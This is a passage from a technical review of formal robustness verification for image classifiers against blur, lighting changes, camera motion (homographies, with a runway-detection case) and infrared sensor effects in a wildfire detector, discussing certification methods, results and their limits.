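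### Blur with one adjustable strength

Software blurs a picture by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a grid of weights called a kernel. DeepCert takes the weights from a bell curve whose width grows with ε. Because the weights depend on the width in a complicated way, Paterson and colleagues tested blur but did not certify against it. Pei and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2017 by describing a blur only by the size of its kernel. Sizes are whole numbers, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has only 223 to check, from 2 by 2 upwards. But a lens drifts out of focus gradually, and the list omits blurs that fall between two sizes.

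Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, choose one kernel as the full-strength blur and vary the strength with a parameter z, from 0 (no blur) to 1 (full strength). Their example is a camera that shakes diagonally. At full strength, a pixel and its upper-right and lower-left neighbours each have a weight of 1/3. At strength z, the pixel has a weight of 1 − 2z/3 and each neighbour has z/3.

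Suppose the pixel is 0.3 and its two neighbours are 0.9 and 0.6. At z = 0.3, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the new value is 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.39. The fully blurred value is 0.6, and going 30% of the way from 0.3 to 0.6 also gives 0.39. This holds for every pixel, so the blurred picture is x + z(b − x), where b is the fully blurred picture. This is the haze formula with b in place of the haze colour, and it fits into the same kind of layer.

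Brückner and Lomuscio tested this on several networks. The largest was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They took 50 pictures that this network labelled correctly and tried to certify each one for all strengths from 0 to 1.

| Kernel size | Box blur (equal weights in a square) | Camera shake at 0° | Camera shake at 45° | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
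| 5 | 22 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| 7 | 14 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| 9 | 10 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

For every picture without a certificate, the verifier found a strength at which the network gives a wrong label. Deciding every case is rare for a network of this size, but with only one parameter, it is practical to keep splitting the range until every section is decided. The certificates are deterministic and took about 75 to 300 seconds per picture on average, depending on the kernel and the range, on a server with a 28-core processor.

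An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed covers all kernels of a given size at once by letting every pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran it on their networks, it certified no images, even with the smallest kernel.

Their results also depend on the direction of the shake. Of 45 handwritten digits, 36 could be certified against the nine-pixel shake at 90°, but only 13 at 135°.

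### A faded blur and a real one

At full strength, a nine-pixel kernel imitates a camera that moves nine pixels during the exposure. At z = 0.5, the centre pixel keeps a weight of 0.56 and the other eight share the rest, so the picture looks sharp with a faint smear over it. A real movement of about half the length, five pixels, would give five pixels a weight of 0.2 each. It would erase stripes that repeat every five pixels along the movement, but the kernel at z = 0.5 leaves them with 44% of their contrast. A certificate for the nine-pixel kernel is therefore weak evidence about shorter movements.

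A small change would repair this for horizontal and vertical shake. Each pixel's weight would be the share of the camera's path that falls on it. A path of six pixels covers five whole pixels and half a pixel at each end, so five weights are 1/6 and two are 1/12. Fading from the five-pixel kernel to the seven-pixel kernel passes through exactly these weights, and through those for every other length between five and seven. Four proofs, for one to three pixels, three to five, five to seven and seven to nine, would then cover every length up to nine with the same kind of layer. Brückner and Lomuscio always start from the unblurred picture, so only their three-pixel kernels have this property.

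In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and colleagues (2026) use the same fading in VeriS, a tool that prepares the layer for existing verifiers. They report that it "successfully verifies 78%" of 5,508 problems with images, sound and heart recordings, but this figure also counts cases where the verifier found a failure. The 1,620 image problems all involve camera shake at 0°, 45° or 90°. With 30 seconds per problem, the verifier proved 1,099, found failures in 456 and left 65 undecided. It proved 97% of the problems with strengths up to 0.1 and 37% of those covering the full range.

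VeriS can also shift different parts of a recording by different amounts, interpolating between neighbouring samples. This could help model the shimmer caused by hot air, although Duong and colleagues tried it only on sound and heart recordings. These shifts enlarged the combined network for one-second voice commands from about 41,000 neurons to 48 million, and the verifier settled only 49% of all problems with such shifts. When a picture shifts both horizontally and vertically, VeriS's layers cannot express bilinear interpolation exactly.

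Real pictures usually contain sensor noise as well as blur. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combine kernels from a continuous range with independent changes to each pixel. They found many more failures in 14,340 test problems, including on networks that had looked highly robust under earlier methods. A certificate for blur alone therefore shouldn't be taken to cover pictures that are also noisy.

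### Why lighting needs more than a brightness setting

A brightness shift is easy to certify, either with a layer like the one for haze or with the smoothing method of Li and colleagues. But it is a poor model of a change in lighting. When the sun sinks, one side of a truck darkens while the other may brighten, the truck's shadow grows, and the glints on the metal move.

Some lighting changes have a simple formula. Light from separate lamps adds up, so a weighted sum of two raw pictures of a scene, each lit by a different lamp, shows the scene with both lamps at any power. This is again linear, so a network layer could represent it exactly. Sunlight is harder to model because the sun moves. When the sun is halfway between two positions, an object casts one shadow between the original two, but a mixture of the pictures taken at those positions shows two faint shadows.

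Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, replace the formula with a conditional variational autoencoder, an established neural network design. They train it on pairs of pictures that show the same scene before and after the change. During training, one network (the encoder) takes both pictures and encodes the change as a list of numbers z, the hidden variables. Another, the generator g, takes z and the first picture and is trained to reproduce the second picture. A third network uses only the first picture to predict which values of z are likely, and the training keeps the encoder's values close to this prediction.

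After training, g(z, x) is the reference image x in a new light, and z has the role that the angle has in a rotation. The perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

where ‖z‖ is the distance from the third network's prediction, measured in units of its predicted spread. To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode pairs that they kept out of training and take the largest distance that any of them needs.

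### Certificates through a generator

Wong and Kolter obtain certificates by randomized smoothing. They add normally distributed noise to z instead of to the pixels and pass each sample through the generator to the classifier. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has at least a share p of the samples, that label also wins for every z within σΦ⁻¹(p) of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, this radius is 2.33. A radius of 10.2, the largest that Wong and Kolter use for corruptions, would need a σ of about 4.4 at the same p. Most samples of z would then be far outside the range used to train the generator.

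With a learned generator, the majority label that the system computes in use may differ from the one this certificate covers, a weakness that a smoothing certificate for brightness avoids because two brightness shifts add up to one. The certificate covers the majority label when noise is added around a particular z, starting from the reference image. In use, the system has only the relit picture from the camera, not the reference image or z. It can relight that picture at random, but relighting a picture twice with a learned generator is not the same as relighting it once with the sum of the two changes. Rotation has a mild form of this problem, because interpolation makes two rotations in a row differ slightly from a single one.

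A deterministic proof would avoid this. If a verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and bounds its output for all z in the region, the result applies directly to the ordinary classifier. Brückner and Lomuscio cite two works, by Mirman and colleagues (2021) and by Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), that verify networks over the hidden variables of a generative model. This is much harder than verification with a single exact layer because the verifier must also carry its bounds through the generator.

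### The corruption and lighting experiments

For their corruption experiment, Wong and Kolter used CIFAR-10 pictures altered by software in twelve ways, including fog, snow, frost and several kinds of blur, all at the highest severity. This gave 600,000 training pictures. Training the generator took 22 hours on one graphics card, and training a classifier against its worst outputs took another 28 hours.

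That classifier labelled 90.3% of the altered test pictures correctly, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary one. When Wong and Kolter searched the learned set for the worst z within a radius of 10.2, its accuracy fell to 55.6%, compared with 10.1% for the ordinary classifier and 17.8% for one trained directly on the altered pictures. These last three figures come from attacks, so they are upper limits on certified accuracy. A radius of 10.2 also leaves out a quarter of the altered pictures, and including all the held-out ones requires a radius of 28.

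The lighting experiments used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lighting conditions. The task was segmentation, which means labeling the material at each point of the picture, so the results apply only loosely to classification. At the largest radius, accuracy under attack was 35.4% after training against the generator's worst outputs and 27.1% after training on the real photographs.

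On ordinary relit photographs, the order was reversed. A network trained on only one lighting angle reached 37.2%. Training on random samples from the generator raised this to 41.5%, and training on the real photographs raised it to 45.2%, so the generator gave only about half the improvement that the real photographs did.

### What the generator leaves out

A proof over S(x) covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, so Wong and Kolter propose two criteria for a good learned set. The set should contain a close approximation of each real changed picture, and random sampling from it should be likely to produce such pictures. They prove that a generator of their kind meets both criteria if it is trained well enough, with an error that shrinks towards zero in the ideal case. They add that this ideal may not be achievable in practice.

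The measured mean squared error for the corruptions was 0.005 per pixel value. If the values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about √(0.005 × 3,072) = 3.9 between a real altered picture and the nearest one in the set. For a certificate to cover the real picture, the classifier would also have to withstand arbitrary pixel changes of that size, but the combined certificates of Li and colleagues only cover changes of up to 0.05.

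Where an exact formula exists, it is the better choice, because its perturbation set reproduces the transformation it defines without error. Wong and Kolter trained a generator on rotated, rescaled and shifted digits, which formulas can describe exactly, and some error remained. Training with one altered copy per digit gave about the same error as training with an unlimited supply.

The set can also be too large. Wong and Kolter show that a generator can be accurate on average and still produce a very inaccurate image at some particular z. They prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, which makes sense for training and attacks. In certification, however, a proof can then fail because of an image that no real lighting could produce.

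Neither criterion guarantees anything about a new scene. Wong and Kolter measure both on test pairs, so the results are statistical estimates that hold only for scenes and lighting similar to those in the collection. A buyer could check this on new pairs by relighting a scene, searching the set for the closest match to the real photograph, and checking whether the classifier labels both correctly. If it mislabels the real photograph while the certificate holds, the generator fails to reproduce something that affects the classification.

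Such pairs are hard to collect outdoors. The sun takes hours to move far enough, and the camera and target have to stay still throughout, while passing clouds can also change the light. A developer could render the pairs by computer instead, but the certificate would then depend on how well the renderer reproduces sunlight.

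## Camera motion over a flat scene: a runway classifier

When a camera moves relative to a flat scene, an exact formula describes how the image changes, whereas the effect of a change in sunlight is hard to write as a formula. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, by Durand, Gariel and colleagues at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, applies this formula to a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is in view. Runways are flat, and a camera on an approaching aircraft constantly moves and turns.

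If a camera rolls about its line of sight, the picture rotates, and the methods for rotation apply. If it turns to the side (yaw) or tips up or down (pitch), the picture shifts and stretches towards its edges, and lines that were parallel in the picture converge. Flying forward enlarges the nearby ground more than the distant ground. No combination of rotation, shift, scaling and shearing can reproduce these effects, because they all keep parallel lines parallel.

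A *homography* can. It is the exact map between two views of the same plane, and it takes a point (u₀, v₀) in one picture to the point (u, v) in the other:

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)

v = (H₂₁u₀ + H₂₂v₀ + H₂₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)

The nine numbers H₁₁ to H₃₃ depend on the camera and its movement. For a rotation, shift, scaling or shear, the denominator is 1 everywhere. When the perspective changes, the denominator varies across the picture because nearer and more distant parts of the plane change size by different amounts.

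### One degree of yaw

Let a and b be a pixel's distances to the right of the picture's centre and below it, and let f be the focal length, measured in pixels. After a yaw of ψ, this pixel takes its value from the following point in the reference image:

a₀ = f · (f sin ψ + a cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

b₀ = f · b / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

With a focal length of 500 pixels and a yaw of 1°, f sin ψ is 8.73 and f cos ψ is 499.92. For the centre pixel, a is 0, so a₀ = 500 × 8.73/499.92 = 8.7 pixels. For a pixel 250 pixels to the right of centre, a₀ = 500 × 258.69/495.56 = 261.0, a movement of 11.0 pixels. The outer pixel moves further because the turn adds 1° to every pixel's viewing angle, and a flat sensor spreads each degree over more pixels towards its edges.

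A pixel that is also 200 pixels below the centre moves 1.8 pixels vertically. Treating this turn as a plain shift of 8.7 pixels would therefore misplace parts of the picture by more than two pixels, which is enough to change some labels.

### From a camera pose to a proof

For a general movement, the matrix of the nine numbers is

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and the picture's centre. R describes how the camera turns, t describes how it moves, and n and d give the plane's direction and distance. The six parameters of a camera pose are three angles and three distances. A parameter range is now a range of poses, such as a yaw between 0° and 5° with the other five parameters fixed.

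If the camera only turns, t is zero and the plane drops out of the formula. The map is therefore exact for any scene, including one with buildings and hills, and flat ground is required only when the camera changes position. This is useful for a camera on a fixed mount that shakes in angle. An aircraft turns about its centre of gravity, not the lens, so its camera also moves a little. If the camera sits 3 m ahead of that point, a yaw of 1° moves it by about 5 cm, which is negligible when the ground in view is hundreds of metres away.

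For every pixel, Durand and colleagues compute the source position at sampled poses and interpolate between the surrounding pixels. They enclose the resulting curve with piecewise-linear bounds, as PWL does, and use a Lipschitz constant to correct them. That constant depends on how much neighbouring pixels differ and on how fast the source position moves. For yaw, the horizontal position moves at the rate

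f (f² + a²) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)².

For the pixel 250 to the right, this rate is at most 11.1 pixels per degree over a range of 0° to 1°. If neighbouring pixels differ by up to 0.3, the pixel's value can change by 3.3 per degree. A margin of 0.001 therefore takes about 1,700 equal pieces here, compared with 250 in the DeepG example. A sensor with more pixels has a longer focal length in pixels, so a sharp edge requires more samples per pixel, and there are also more pixels to sample.

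The Lipschitz constant fails where the denominator is zero. For this pixel, that happens at a yaw of 63.4°, where its line of sight is perpendicular to the camera's original one and its source position goes to infinity. The rate of change is then unbounded, so no margin is large enough. Durand and colleagues exclude such angles from the range. In their tests, these angles were all at least 72°, far beyond the turns they wanted to certify.

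The last step uses VENUS, a verifier adapted to accept piecewise-linear bounds. Like Marabou, VENUS settles every case given enough time. But it searches everything between the bounds, so a counterexample it finds may be an image that no camera pose produces.

The certificate also depends on the code being correct. An update from April 2026 lists fixes to the PWL code, one of which adds the slope of the bounding line as a missing term in the Lipschitz constant. Without that term, the constant can be too small, and the corrected line may still cross the curve it is supposed to bound.

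### Speed and tightness

PWL cannot handle perspective, so Durand and colleagues compared the two tools on ordinary rotations. For a range of 5° on CIFAR-10, their version computed the bounds in 98.7 seconds per picture and PWL took 910.3 seconds, a reduction they report as 89%. For a range of 20°, the reduction was 40%. Their bounds were 1% tighter than PWL's at 5° and 7% tighter at 20°.

Perspective changes took much longer. On CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took an average of 1,859 seconds on a laptop, and verification took only another 41. Super-DeepG, also designed with runways in mind, took under eight seconds for rotations on a GPU. It needs only sampled pixel values and a Lipschitz constant, and the homography provides both, so combining the two methods looks feasible.

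### Results on competition networks

Durand and colleagues then took networks from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, and tried to certify them against each kind of camera motion. They used 100 pictures from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The effects in the table are for a camera that looks horizontally over level ground.

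| Motion | Effect on the picture | Requires a flat scene | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 certified | GTSRB certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | Rotation | No | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | Perspective | No | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | Perspective | No | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | Perspective | Yes | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | Shear | Yes | 73% | 83% | 0% |
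| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | Vertical stretch | Yes | 53% | 24% | 0% |

They conclude that even networks trained to resist adversarial pixel changes can be "highly vulnerable" to camera motion. Their figures don't fully support this conclusion, because a missing certificate doesn't show that a network would fail under a real camera pose, and they report no attacks with actual transformed pictures.

On MNIST, they certified 76% of the pictures for a yaw of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. This drop seems to reflect the proof method as much as the networks, because they verified each range in one piece. They say the usual remedy is to split the range, which had helped DeepG.

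Their procedure also moves every bound outwards by at least its tolerance of 0.01, or about 2.6 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If a network cannot withstand independent changes of that size in all pixels, the proof will fail no matter how little the camera moves.

The zeros for the traffic signs may be due to the network's fragility. The network comes from a competition benchmark that tests whether three traffic-sign networks withstand small pixel changes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that no tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 problems, while the best tool found failures in 36. Results on such a fragile network are weak evidence about the effect of camera motion in particular.

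The distances in metres are also hard to interpret. When a camera at height h moves sideways by a distance s, a ground point b pixels below the horizon shifts by b·s/h pixels, so only the ratio of movement to height matters. Durand and colleagues do not state the camera height they assumed, and there is no natural choice of height for an image of a handwritten digit.

The way the picture's edge was filled had a moderate effect on the share of pictures certified. For a yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, the share was 34% with black filling and 42% with the picture mirrored at its border. At 5°, the figures were 7% and 9%.

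### The runway study

The runway classifier reports whether a runway is visible, which the pilot uses to help decide whether to continue the approach or go around. Durand and colleagues trained it on LARD, a collection of runway pictures taken on approach, and shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, small enough for the verifier to process. They counted a runway as visible if it covered more than 25 pixels and as absent if it covered less than one. They left out pictures between these limits, which makes the task easier than a real approach, where a distant runway grows through those sizes.

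The network is small, and its design comes from the 2021 competition. Its training included random rotations of up to 10° and mild perspective distortions, but nothing aimed at certification. With no camera motion, it recognised 161 of 187 visible runways in the test pictures and correctly reported no runway in 433 of the other 469 pictures, for an overall accuracy of 91% (594 of 656).

They took a sample of these 594 pictures for verification and certified 16% of the sample for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1°. They do not say how many pictures were in the sample or how the results differ between directions. If the sample was representative, certified accuracy over all test pictures would be about 14% for movement and 1% for turns.

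The figure for turns is plausible for a network with this training. If the camera's view is 60° wide, a 1° turn shifts a picture of this size by about half a pixel, which can considerably change the values of pixels at a sharp edge.

The 16% for movement is harder to attribute to the network. On a normal 3° approach, an aircraft 1 km from touchdown is about 52 m high. If the horizon runs through the middle of the picture, the nearest visible ground is 16 pixels below it, and a sideways movement of 10 cm shifts that ground by 16 × 0.1/52 = 0.03 pixels. Where neighbouring pixels differ by 0.3, this changes the value by about 0.01, and by less for ground further away. That change is no larger than the tolerance in the competition tests. If the runway study used the same tolerance, the low share probably reflects loose bounds more than the network's sensitivity to movement, unless the assumed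 camera was much closer to the ground.

A range of 10 cm is also far too small for flight, since an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers that distance in 1.4 milliseconds. Certifying adjacent 10 cm ranges along a single path, in a single set of weather conditions, would take 10,000 reference images per kilometre. A useful range would be several metres in each direction, with all six pose parameters varying together, whereas the competition tests varied one at a time. Dividing each parameter's range into ten would produce a million sections.

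Better training would probably help most, as it did for shifted digits, and Durand and colleagues themselves name robust training as the next step.

### Where the ground is not flat

For camera movement, Durand and colleagues assume that everything in view lies on one plane and that no object hides another. Parallax breaks these assumptions in real scenes, because nearby objects shift against the background when the camera moves.

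A hangar 25 m high stands 200 m from a camera that is 50 m above the ground. With a focal length of 500 pixels, moving the camera 1 m sideways shifts the hangar's roof by 500 × 1/200 = 2.5 pixels in the image. The homography treats the roof as a patch of ground on the same line of sight, 400 m away, and shifts it by only 1.25 pixels. In general, the homography underestimates the shift by a fraction equal to the object's height divided by the camera's height. For a fire engine 3 m high, the error at this altitude is 6%.

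The assumption therefore suits a high aircraft much better than a car, whose camera sits about as high as the roofs around it. For those roofs, the formula misses the sideways movement entirely. The formula also gets less accurate during a landing. Once the aircraft has descended to 10 m, the hangar rises above the horizon and the formula moves its roof in the wrong direction. Hills cause the same kind of error as buildings, and ground lower than the assumed flat surface moves less than the formula predicts. Moving the camera past a building also reveals ground that the reference image didn't show, which no formula can fill in.

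*CamFlow+* (2026), which presents a method for estimating camera motion between video frames, reports that its predecessor, CamFlow, aligned frames in scenes with parallax with fewer visible errors than methods that fit a single homography. In a runway picture, the formula holds for the runway itself, but at the minimum size of 25 pixels the runway fills only 2.4% of the frame. The classifier also processes the rest of the frame, which may contain trees, terminals and high ground.

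The formula also assumes that the lens distortion is known. Most lenses bend straight lines slightly, especially near the edges of the picture, so the developer has to measure the distortion and correct each picture before classifying it. If heat or a knock later changes the lens, the correction will be off, which affects both turns and movements. A developer could widen each pixel's bounds to allow for a small error, but would lose some certificates.

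### Scenes in three dimensions

Camera motion smoothing (2022) and pixel-wise smoothing (2024), both by Hu, Liu and colleagues, do not need a flat scene. Both use randomized smoothing, so their certificates are probabilistic. Durand and colleagues point out that both also need a point cloud of the scene. This is a dense set of measured points in space from which a program can compute the view from any camera pose, including which parts of the scene block others.

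Camera motion smoothing randomly varies the camera's pose, while pixel-wise smoothing randomly changes the pixels. The certificate applies to the majority label, so a system that uses random poses needs the point cloud during operation to compute the views it votes on. With random pixel changes, the system needs only the camera's own picture, and the point cloud is required only for the proof. An airport can survey the surroundings of its runway to build the point cloud, but someone who has to recognise vehicles in unfamiliar terrain usually can't.

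Hu, Liu and colleagues also supplied MetaRoom, the camera-motion benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026. It contains 100 problems with indoor objects in 20 classes and pictures of 32 by 56 pixels. For each problem, they computed views from a point cloud over a small range of poses and recorded the lowest and highest value of every pixel. The verifier must prove that the label holds for every picture within these limits. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools tied for first place. Each proved 93 problems, found failures in six and left one undecided.

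The ranges tested are too small for this problem to count as solved. Examples are 0.01 mm for movement and 0.00025° for turning. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the same values for the previous year. The 1° range in the runway study is 4,000 times as wide. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a turn of 0.00025° moves the centre of the picture by only 0.002 pixels, so it is surprising that the tools found any failures. A likely reason is that each pixel shows the point of the cloud nearest to the camera, and a tiny movement can replace that point with one of a different colour. The limits would then include sudden jumps that a real camera would smooth out.

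Another benchmark in the same competition uses a learned generator to produce the camera's view from an aircraft on a taxiway. The generator takes four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. A second network uses the picture to steer, and the verifier has to prove that this network's output stays close to a simple linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and showing that it fails in one. Problems with only four inputs are much easier than those with thousands of independent pixels, but the proofs apply only to the generator's pictures of the taxiway.

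## Sensor blur in an airborne infrared detector

Even when an aircraft flies steadily, two infrared sensors of the same model spread a point of heat over their pixels slightly differently, because no two sets of optics are made exactly alike. The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems, represented this variation as a range of parameters. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a wildfire detector raises the alarm for every sensor within that range. This appears to be the only published attempt to certify a network on infrared images.

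### The detector and its target

Infrared sensors at several points on the aircraft film its surroundings. A search network scans the frames for suspicious spots and cuts out a small crop around each. A classifier then tests whether the spot is a fire. It takes two crops of 25 by 25 pixels, one from an earlier frame without the fire and one from the current frame, and returns a single score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

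All the proofs concern the classifier, which has 92,481 parameters. If the search network misses a fire, the classifier never receives it, so a certificate does not help.

From a long distance, a fire that has just started is smaller than one pixel, so it has no visible shape. The size and shape of the spot in the image come almost entirely from the optics. The survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes the same difficulty for small infrared targets in general, which give a weak signal against a cluttered background and have no shape or texture to identify them by.

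Suppose the blur follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a pixel. A fire at the center of a pixel would put 0.68 × 0.68, or about 47%, of its energy into that pixel. At a corner where four pixels meet, it would put about 23% into each. The brightest pixel can therefore differ by more than a factor of two between frames of the same fire. With slightly worse optics and a standard deviation of 0.6 pixels, the two shares would fall to 35% and 20%.

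### The blur property

The sensor's manufacturer supplied a function ψ(x, y, σ) that returns the share of the fire's energy in each pixel of a 5 by 5 patch. Here x and y give the position of the fire within the centre pixel, and σ is the blur width. Multiplying ψ by an intensity I gives the patch for a fire of that strength, and adding the patch to a recorded background b gives the picture. With s for the classifier's score, the property is

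s(b + I · ψ(x, y, σ)) ≥ τ

for every position, every blur width in the manufacturing range and every intensity between I₀ and I₁. This is a certificate whose reference image is a background without a fire and whose transformation plants one.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Position x, y | The fire lies somewhere within the centre pixel | −0.5 to 0.5 pixels |
| Blur width σ | Production tolerances of the optics | Confidential |
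| Lowest intensity I₀ | Monte Carlo tests of the classifier | Confidential |
| Highest intensity I₁ | Limits of the sensor and its manufacture | Confidential |
| Threshold τ | The permitted false-alarm rate | Not given |

Choosing the range of positions requires no judgement, as long as the search network centres its crop on the right pixel. The manufacturer modelled the blur by simulating the optics and confirmed the blur function with laboratory measurements. According to Refaeli and colleagues, the modelling error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Few of the transformations that researchers certify have been checked in this way.

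The developers ran the classifier on extensive flight recordings without fires and set the threshold τ so that the average false alarm rate met the operational requirement. They then used Monte Carlo tests, which try many random cases, to find a minimum intensity that the classifier detects satisfactorily. The proof checks whether detection holds for every setting from that intensity upwards, including those the random tests missed.

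False alarms are controlled only statistically, by choosing τ on fire-free recordings. The blur queries do not rule them out, because a network that gave every picture a high score would pass every query.

The property also varies the blur only for the fire. A sensor with a wider blur would smear the terrain too, but the background keeps the blur of the sensor that recorded it. The difference is probably small over smooth ground and larger over rocks or scattered trees.

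### A network that imitates the blur function

Verifiers accept networks made of standard operations, and the manufacturer's simulation is not such a network. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained another network, with 18,521 parameters, to approximate it. This network takes x, y, σ and I and returns the 25 pixel values. A fixed layer adds these values to the background and passes the result to the classifier. The verifier treats the whole chain as one network with four inputs. The haze and blur layers for optical images work the same way, except that they compute their formulas exactly.

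Refaeli and colleagues call the imitation error negligible because it was below the sensor's noise floor on both the training samples and a separate validation set. They do not say whether they mean the average error or the largest. They also do not prove that the imitation stays close to ψ between the samples, and they list verifying this network as future work. The certificates are therefore deterministic for the imitated blur, but applying them to the real blur relies on an estimate of the imitation error from samples.

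Comparing the imitation error with noise pixel by pixel can also understate the error's effect. Noise varies randomly between pixels and partly cancels out, but the imitation error is the same every time for a given setting and may shift all pixels in the same direction. Noise of one unit per pixel typically changes the sum of 25 pixels by √25 = 5 units, while an imitation that is half a unit too bright in every pixel changes it by 12.5 units. The actual errors probably have mixed signs, which would make their effect smaller.

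The error matters most when scores are near the threshold τ. Many scores at I₀ will be only just above τ, because I₀ is close to the faintest fire that the classifier reliably detects. If the lowest score for the imitated blur exceeds τ by 0.001, the real blur could still produce a score below τ.

A developer could close this gap in several ways. If ψ had a short formula, such as the bell curve above, a verifier could process it without an imitation. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) presents GenBaB, which extends the splitting of hard cases to general nonlinear functions, including those with several inputs. For a simulation without a short formula, DeepG's linear bounds on each of the 25 pixel values look suitable, but the manufacturer would have to supply a Lipschitz constant. The developer could also keep the imitation, prove a limit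 on its error and allow each pixel to vary by that much, but the verifier would then issue fewer certificates.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) has a similar gap. It places a learned image generator in front of a control network and estimates the generator's quality from the distance between training images and the nearest generated ones. The veriFIRE developers are in a better position because they can compute the exact blur for any setting and immediately check any counterexample by running the manufacturer's function with the same four numbers.

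### A stronger fire must not lower the score

The project began with a different property. Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022) found in *veriFIRE* that potential clients had little interest in robustness against small pixel changes. Clients wanted assurance that if the system detects a small fire, it will also detect a stronger one in the same situation.

A fire smaller than a pixel adds its signal to the background, so the current frame is b + αt, where b is the background, t is the fire's pattern and α is its strength. For a fixed background and pattern, the frame is linear in α, so a layer with α as its only input can represent it exactly. Refaeli and colleagues take α = 1 as the baseline and require the score at every α up to 2 to be at least as high as the baseline score. Amir and colleagues had defined a stricter requirement, in which the score may never fall as α rises. The newer requirement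 allows the score to rise and then fall, as long as it doesn't drop below the baseline score.

Neither version exactly matches what the clients asked for. With a threshold of 0.9, a fire whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.97 violates the property, even though the alarm still sounds. A fire whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 satisfies it, even though the system misses the fire at both strengths. To match the clients' request, the verifier would check that every fire the classifier detects at baseline keeps a score above τ, which would only require changing a number in the query.

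### What the verifier proved

Refaeli and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting. Each query concerns one recorded background.

| | Intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Queries | 2,011 | 2,011 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56.4%) | 548 (27.3%) |
| Counterexample found | 877 (43.6%) | 212 (10.5%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,251 (62.2%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
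| Average time for a counterexample | 212 s | 44 s |
| Hardware per query | One CPU | One GPU |

They give the number of blur queries as 1,698 in one place and 2,011 in another, and the counts add up to 2,011.

The verifier settled every intensity query in under five minutes, and 44% of them failed, which is surprising for such a natural requirement. How serious these failures are depends on how many of the 877 scores fell below the alarm threshold, a number Refaeli and colleagues do not report.

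For blur, the verifier had a time limit of four hours per query. The published average of 2,188 seconds counts undecided queries as zero seconds. Counting them at four hours each raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, or three hours, and the total to about 6,200 hours of GPU time. Counterexamples usually turned up within a minute, so many of the undecided queries probably have none and only need a longer proof. Even so, a buyer who requires a certificate can rely on only the 27% of backgrounds that were certified.

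Classifier size does not explain the difficulty, since Brückner and Lomuscio settled all their blur cases on a network more than 100 times as large. They had only one range to split, whereas here there are four. The imitation network also loosens the bounds before they reach the classifier. Training the classifier for certification made a large difference for rotations and might help here too.

Refaeli and colleagues look for the background textures and target settings that lead to counterexamples, and use what they find to guide retraining. They also caution that industrial networks are often larger than theirs.

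### Errors in gain and offset

An infrared sensor's pixels do not all respond equally to the same heat. Oz, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous temperature estimation and nonuniformity correction from multiple frames*, model the reading of a pixel as

reading = g · T + d,

where T is the temperature of the scene at that point. The gain g and the offset d differ between pixels. The straight line is an approximation, because the radiated power grows with the fourth power of the absolute temperature. Around 300 K (27 °C), it underestimates the increase in power by about 2.5% for an object 5 degrees warmer and by 9.5% for one 20 degrees warmer.

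Each such camera needs its own calibration, which factories commonly do at two temperatures to solve for g and d. In uncooled cameras, both values then drift over several minutes as the camera warms up or cools down, so some error always remains.

This error is easy to write as a perturbation set. If a pixel reads 25 degrees, with a gain uncertain by 1% and an offset uncertain by 0.05 degrees, the correct reading lies within 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 degrees of 25. Each pixel gets its own interval because the errors can differ from pixel to pixel. The usual limit on pixel change is therefore the right description here, though it suits rotation and brightness badly. Existing verifiers accept it directly. If a whole column shares an error because the same electronics read it out, a linear layer with one parameter per column describes the error more tightly.

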